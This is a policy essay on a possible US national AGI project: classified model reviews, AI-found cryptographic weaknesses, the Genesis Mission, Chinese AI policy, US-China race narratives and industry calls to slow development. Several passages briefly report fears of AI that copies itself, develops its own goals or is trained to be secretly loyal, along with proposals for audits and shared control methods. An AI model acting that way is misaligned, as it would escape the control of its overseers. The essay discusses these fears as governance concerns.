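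The finished review procedure is classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that it covers closed models with dangerous abilities, limits the use of a new model by the developer's own staff during the 30 days, and exempts open-source models. If the report is accurate, the limit on staff use is the most far-reaching provision, since it would restrict what a company does internally with models it has not released. The open-source exemption is the largest gap, since it leaves out GLM-5.3, the strongest hacking model that anyone can download.

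The US government is reviewing the developers who already restrict their models most. It has fewer options with the others, because its orders don't bind companies in China. R&D World reports that American authorities have banned DeepSeek from official devices, but the ban only protects government networks and doesn't affect anyone who wants to misuse the model.

### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. AI models have become good at that kind of mathematics. In July Anthropic published two results its researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any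 system in use, and Anthropic described both openly.

In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards that the US government has approved to resist quantum computers. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

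VandeHei gave more of the government's side the day after the statement. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The joint statement contains no promise to do so, and it defends such testing as the ordinary way cryptographers find out whether a system deserves trust.

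The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is the technology view, and two companies finding weaknesses separately is some evidence for it. Yet they are keeping their methods secret, which is worth doing only if secrecy delays others. The two positions can both be reasonable, because even if a rival is certain to find the weakness eventually, the banks and governments that need to replace their encryption benefit from every month before that happens. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

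Two earlier cases suggest how long such secrecy can last. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principle of public-key encryption, on which secure websites now depend. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but American academics published the same idea in 1976, about four years after the GCHQ discovery. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful method for attacking ciphers. They made their own cipher resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it around 1990, about sixteen years later, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the story in 1994. AI may shorten such intervals, since a rival no longer needs an exceptional mathematician to repeat the discovery.

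In a national project, the same agency that wanted to read foreign messages would have decided whether to warn the public that their own messages were at risk. The NSA already faced that conflict in December, and it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, with instructions for moving to safer encryption. It had good reason to, because at least two other organisations knew about the problem and a foreign laboratory might have found it next. An agency that believed no one else knew would have felt less pressure to speak. VandeHei considers the episode an example of good AI governance.

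### What the Genesis Mission is

The US programme that most resembles a Manhattan Project for AI, at least in its language, began with an executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The instructions that follow are more modest, and the order doesn't mention AGI. The energy secretary must build a platform that joins the government's supercomputers and scientific data with AI tools, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Within 60 days the secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Within 270 days the department was to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order provides no money, and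 the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

The awards since then match that description. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a three-year, 60-million-dollar effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) added 12 larger projects worth 159 million dollars. One simulates a fusion device, another enlarges a database of RNA structures for training AI models, and a third helps laboratories run particle accelerators.

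By October there were 297 projects, and UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing Science News, puts the first year's total at 434 million dollars. Most of the awards were small nine-month grants. Chessen and Martell estimated that the original Manhattan Project would cost about 100 billion dollars a year at today's scale, so the awards come to less than 0.5 per cent of that. The awards total excludes the national laboratories' existing supercomputers, which are worth much more.

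Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. Industry partners supply AI models to researchers on its projects, so the government is a customer for frontier models, much as it is for electricity, a comparison that opponents of Aschenbrenner's forecast often make. The order also calls for training models, but these are specialised scientific ones.

Some of the science is military. Nuclear Engineering International counted three challenges about nuclear weapons and deterrence among the first 26, alongside seven about civil nuclear power. The Department of Energy's expanded list, *Genesis Mission*, includes designing and producing the nuclear deterrent, tracing the origin of nuclear material, and American "space superiority". According to a department fact sheet, this branch is meant to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable and to speed up the development of materials for defence.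 If AI helps weapons scientists here, the danger will come from the project's decision to work on nuclear weapons, which general progress in AI would not have determined.

The administration's vocabulary obscures all this. In July the Energy Department's announcements still used "AI", but by October they had switched to "Super Intelligence", or SI. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which presents Genesis as a joint effort of 15 federal agencies, carries the headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The same site offers "SI literacy" lessons for schoolchildren, so the term there plainly means ordinary AI. A reader in Beijing who saw only the headline might well conclude that the United States had started the project Aschenbrenner predicted.

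Genesis could still become the base for an AGI project. It gives the government a secure platform that can train large models, procedures for vetting users, and partnerships with companies that know how to build frontier systems. A later president who wanted such a project would start with more than Roosevelt had in 1941.

### What is documented about China

China has a compulsory review, which the American order expressly does not create. Since 2023 companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the country's internet regulator. The rules mostly concern political content, requiring chatbot output to reflect "core socialist values", and were not designed to test whether a model can break into a network.

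The best-documented military use is of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted it into a question-answering tool for military work. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but the ban made no practical difference because Meta had chosen to let anyone download the model's parameters. The tool was a research prototype, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese forces use in the field.

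In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying its research helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis, and neither side published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

Z.ai nevertheless put GLM-5.3 online for the whole world, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3. Beijing could have stopped both releases through the licences and other controls that The Cairo Review describes, and it probably would have if it regarded the models chiefly as weapons. Up to October 2026, then, China seems to have treated the hacking skills of its companies' models much as Washington did before Mythos, as something that comes with a commercial product. China may have stronger models that it doesn't publish, but that would be hard to see from outside, as it is for Anthropic and OpenAI.

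### Making a central project safer

If a government merges the laboratories, much will depend on the rules it adopts, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse took up in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* found that the companies' own rules lack thresholds, which suggests where to start. A merged project could set them before training begins by writing down which result stops the work and who has the authority to order the stop. That person shouldn't be someone whose career depends on finishing first. The Manhattan Project physicists who learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb had no such rule to invoke, and only Rotblat left the project.

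Other proposals deal with misuse by the project's own leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) recommend that developers prohibit helping anyone seize power, both in their models' instructions and in their government contracts. They also want independent auditors to check that nobody has trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and want several bodies, including those that oversee the executive, to have access to strong AI. A national project could adopt all of this, but it would be auditing itself unless the auditors answered to someone outside the project.

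Secrecy makes that last condition hard to meet. Many of the checks on AI companies in 2026 worked because more than one organisation was involved and some of their work was public. When sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos, OpenAI's similar scores and the UK institute's tests gave people a way to judge the accusation. Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons because Anthropic could sue. A merged, classified project would have no rival to compare it with and no supplier that could sue the government, and its employees would risk prison for talking to a reporter.

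Agencies reply that they have internal checks. In a Defense One (2026) article on the NSA's plans to adopt AI faster, Tim Kosiba, a senior official at the agency, promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of the models complied with the law. The NSA's history gives some reason for doubt. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which lawyers and internal auditors supervised. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. Two years later an ordinary appeals court, after hearing arguments from both sides, ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

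Companies are unelected and keep secrets too, so secrecy counts against a national project only to the extent that the project would be more closed than they are. On present evidence, it would be. Congress could narrow the difference by giving cleared inspectors the right to see everything and report to it directly, by requiring the project to publish test scores without the methods behind them, and by setting a date by which officials must release the record of major decisions. Oppenheimer's committee had eminent scientists and full access, and was about as good an internal check as a secret programme can have. Truman still overruled it within three months, and the public couldn't read its report until the 1970s.

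## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what drives the pace

Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee because he accepted that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. American officials now make a similar argument about China and AI. If China isn't racing, the main argument for a national AGI project is much weaker. But if companies are already racing each other without a government organising them, opponents can't blame a national project for starting the race.

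### What would count as racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its decisions about frontier AI are "primarily driven by the goal to speed up" its own development and so reach AGI before anyone else. They expect a racing country to avoid rules that would slow its own developers and to try to slow its rival's. They also think a race needs a finish line, such as a decisive strategic advantage. Competition over economic output doesn't have one, because no level of output would end it.

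By this definition, a government can want its companies to beat foreign ones without racing to AGI, and it can reject regulation simply because it wants economic growth. Outsiders can't see motives, so they infer them from behaviour. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models.

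AI development is becoming more secretive in some ways. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The American procedure for reviewing new models is classified, and OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping secret how they found weaknesses in encryption. But American companies still sell frontier models to the public, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot still let anyone download theirs.

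### A story told in Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in his chapter "The most dangerous fiction" that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and agree. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

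*When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, April 2026) traces the idea of a US-China AI race through adverts, industry papers, congressional hearings and official policy to examine who promoted it and what they gained. A companion article by one of the four, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, starts in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

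Other companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

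American politicians of both parties have adopted the language of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. In his farewell address that January, Joe Biden had said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false, since a firm can profit from a real threat. The method shows how the idea spread, but the evidence about China has to come from elsewhere. The works that deny that there is a race also depend on one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh on China's intentions, and rely on him again in their 2026 paper with Rendall. Most of that paper's other sources on China's behaviour predate Mythos.

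The article discloses a possible conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's policy towards China.

### Chips for sale

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials had worried about anyone misusing AI, but in 2021 and 2022 they came to focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first and use it to gain power. So they decided to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. These two policies are close to what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing country to do, and the United States adopted them without a national project.

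The Trump administration still talked about a race but loosened the export controls. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the administration's priority became exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world. On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee on each sale. Babic and Wong (2026) report that many critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of "selling out" national security. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

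The government also tightened some controls. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes conditions on the H200 sales and new limits on shipping chipmaking machinery to factories in China. Selling the chips while restricting the machinery makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on American suppliers. David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

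A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought it would settle the balance of power, would probably not sell its rival the hardware at any price. The chip sales are therefore good evidence that the White House wasn't racing to AGI in the strict sense at the end of 2025, though it was competing hard for markets. They are weaker evidence of its current aims, because Trump approved them four months before Mythos appeared.

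Official language in late 2026 still mixes the two kinds of competition. Under a headline about a race, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. That describes a competition for market share, which has no finish line. The site's list of achievements includes faster permits for data centres and exports of American chips and models.

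### What China's leaders want

Until this year, Chinese policy documents gave little sign of a sprint to AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It is much more definite about adoption. The Ukrainian site ITnews reports that the plan mentions AI more than 50 times and aims to have the technology in 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Beijing differs from America in caring most about wide use that officials can monitor and steer.

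Chinese state support for AI is large, but most of it isn't for AGI. The Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan plan (roughly 140 billion dollars) to finance companies across the AI industry over five years. In January 2026 Xi Jinping called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to developing AI at home. However, TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had already left data centres with unused computing power. Transformer found no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI by the American method would need to do. Z.ai had raised about 2 billion dollars from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI.

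Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model made Beijing more anxious to catch up. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes alarm in the Chinese government. Officials pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, and in August Z.ai said it had done so. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

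Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the Five-Year Plan. In July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would spend the next two years working towards AI that can improve itself. He called this the "Touch High Project" and said Z.ai would also spend billions on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

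Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI might develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though the article did not call for slowing down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest such warning yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

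The most recent statements from people close to the Chinese government are similar. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to Chinese state security, wrote in a Party newspaper in late November that security competition was moving from equipment to algorithms. He wanted China to rely less on foreign technology, stockpile strategic materials and pass AI laws faster, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). In early December Gao Wen, a member of the state's advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears shouldn't hold back development. He would restrict only systems that might escape the limits of their design or change their own goals, according to a TASS report.

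This evidence suggests that China wants to catch up quickly but hasn't organised itself to reach superintelligence first. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but are not convinced by superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they have less reason to risk everything to get there first, but also less reason to accept limits meant to prevent a danger they consider remote.

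Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing didn't start a race to AGI, but that is less reassuring than it was in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading models at hacking, and the developers of these open-weight models now want to build AI that improves itself. China could reach dangerous capabilities soon after the United States even if its government never made AGI a national goal.

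### Companies that race on their own

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to restrain either. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees only the race among companies, in an essay for The Wire China headlined *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

There is plenty of evidence that companies are racing. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares while competing for the same customers. Unlike the two governments, these companies have also named a finish line, since they say they are trying to build AGI. No national project or government order made them race.

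The Chinese reaction to Mythos is harder to explain for people who blame national projects. Anthropic was suing the Trump administration when it announced the model. Chinese officials were alarmed by what the model could do, even though it came from a company at odds with its own government and not from an American national project. They may still have seen Anthropic as an arm of American power, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for keeping chips from China.

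It's less clear how much a declared national project would add. Trump's decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence" was a small test of whether grand official language alarms Beijing. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, who complained that a new name wouldn't solve AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Neither response sounds alarmed. But Chinese officials could easily tell that the new term meant ordinary AI, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a real merger of the American laboratories.

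American trade policy against China has had a clearer effect. Xi complained in July about countries stretching national security too far, a veiled reference to the chip controls, and he has pushed China to supply its own AI industry. According to Phenomenal World, the controls were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

The language of racing also affects Chinese debates about safety. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is a single remark, but it fits what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

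### Employees and executives ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" AI development once AI systems do much of the work. The letter didn't ask for an immediate halt. Earlier that month the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it altogether. Bostrom also accepts that the capability will arrive and argues about when.

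Amodei joined these calls on 12 September, about six weeks after the letter. In an essay he asked for slower progress in AI capabilities and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees. According to Savage Minds' *The Blind Leading the Sighted*, Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

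Trump rejected the idea the next day. Asked about the warnings, he said that the United States led China and that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He added that the companies didn't agree among themselves about what the rules should be.

Others in Washington questioned the companies' motives. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Vice President JD Vance compared their request for regulation to a Trojan horse. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned of "regulatory capture", in which large firms welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for outside evaluators far more easily than a start-up could, but it doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees had asked for much the same thing in July.

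Beijing was just as suspicious. A foreign ministry spokesman described the American appeals to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hobble a rival. Amodei had given him some grounds for this. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and asked the United States to keep its chip controls, which made his appeal for everyone to slow down difficult to believe because the controls would slow China more.

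In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December, in "AI leaders beg", that Sacks again called the proposal regulatory capture.

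American companies would lose a lot of ground during a 90-day wait if Chinese companies kept going. The leading open-weight models trailed by about 4 to 7 months in hacking skill, so one wait could use up around half of such a lead, and two in a row most or all of it. The loss would be somewhat smaller than this, because the followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy, and because American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Still, its possible size explains why even a modest delay leads to an argument about China.

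Alexandr Wang has visibly changed his emphasis. As head of Scale AI, he paid for a full-page newspaper advert the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he was warning that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and to leave its "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

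### Who could slow the companies

A company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but its competitors don't have to wait, and its investors and employees may leave for a faster rival.

The companies could agree to slow down together, but American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they supply. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

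The lawsuit may fail, because several executives publicly agreeing with an essay is not obviously the same as making a deal. But it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against joint promises. A law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with one another. So a slowdown of the whole American industry would probably need the government. The voluntary safety agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others reached with the White House on 29 September doesn't have the force of law.

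American law cannot slow a Chinese company, so the United States would also need an agreement with China or would have to accept losing some of its lead. Only governments can negotiate and verify such an agreement. The project view is right that the state matters, but the state matters most as a regulator and negotiator, and it can fill both roles without building any AI.

### Would a government that wants to win slow down?

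Aschenbrenner hoped that a country with a clear lead could use some of it to work on safety. In remarks reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Trump put the United States' lead at about a year, which he considered a very long time in AI, and said he was far more worried about losing the race than about AI itself. He treated the lead as a reason to keep going. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about a safety agreement once it was ahead.

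Trump's attitude doesn't settle the question for every future government, and his reasons were partly economic, since he also told his followers not to kill the golden goose. But anyone in office would face much the same incentives. Politicians who have told voters that the country must win find it hard to explain a pause. Hadshar and Davidson predicted this problem for a merged project, but it evidently arises without a merger.

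The same administration has slowed AI in particular cases. It reportedly held up the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, partly because it feared that China would steal the results. In each case the delay also served national security. A government that wants to win the race has reasons to restrain companies, especially when a release would help its rival. It has much less reason to slow work that it can keep secret, and a national project would make more of the work secret.

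Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share methods for controlling superintelligence, which wouldn't require any of them to give up a lead. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that learned how to control one would have good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a warhead more useful in war, while a method for controlling a very capable AI could make the AI safe enough to deploy.

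The two governments have begun to talk about AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump, who by then was saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super", announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official account added little detail. The only specific commitment Bessent described would limit how armies use AI, but not how fast companies build it.
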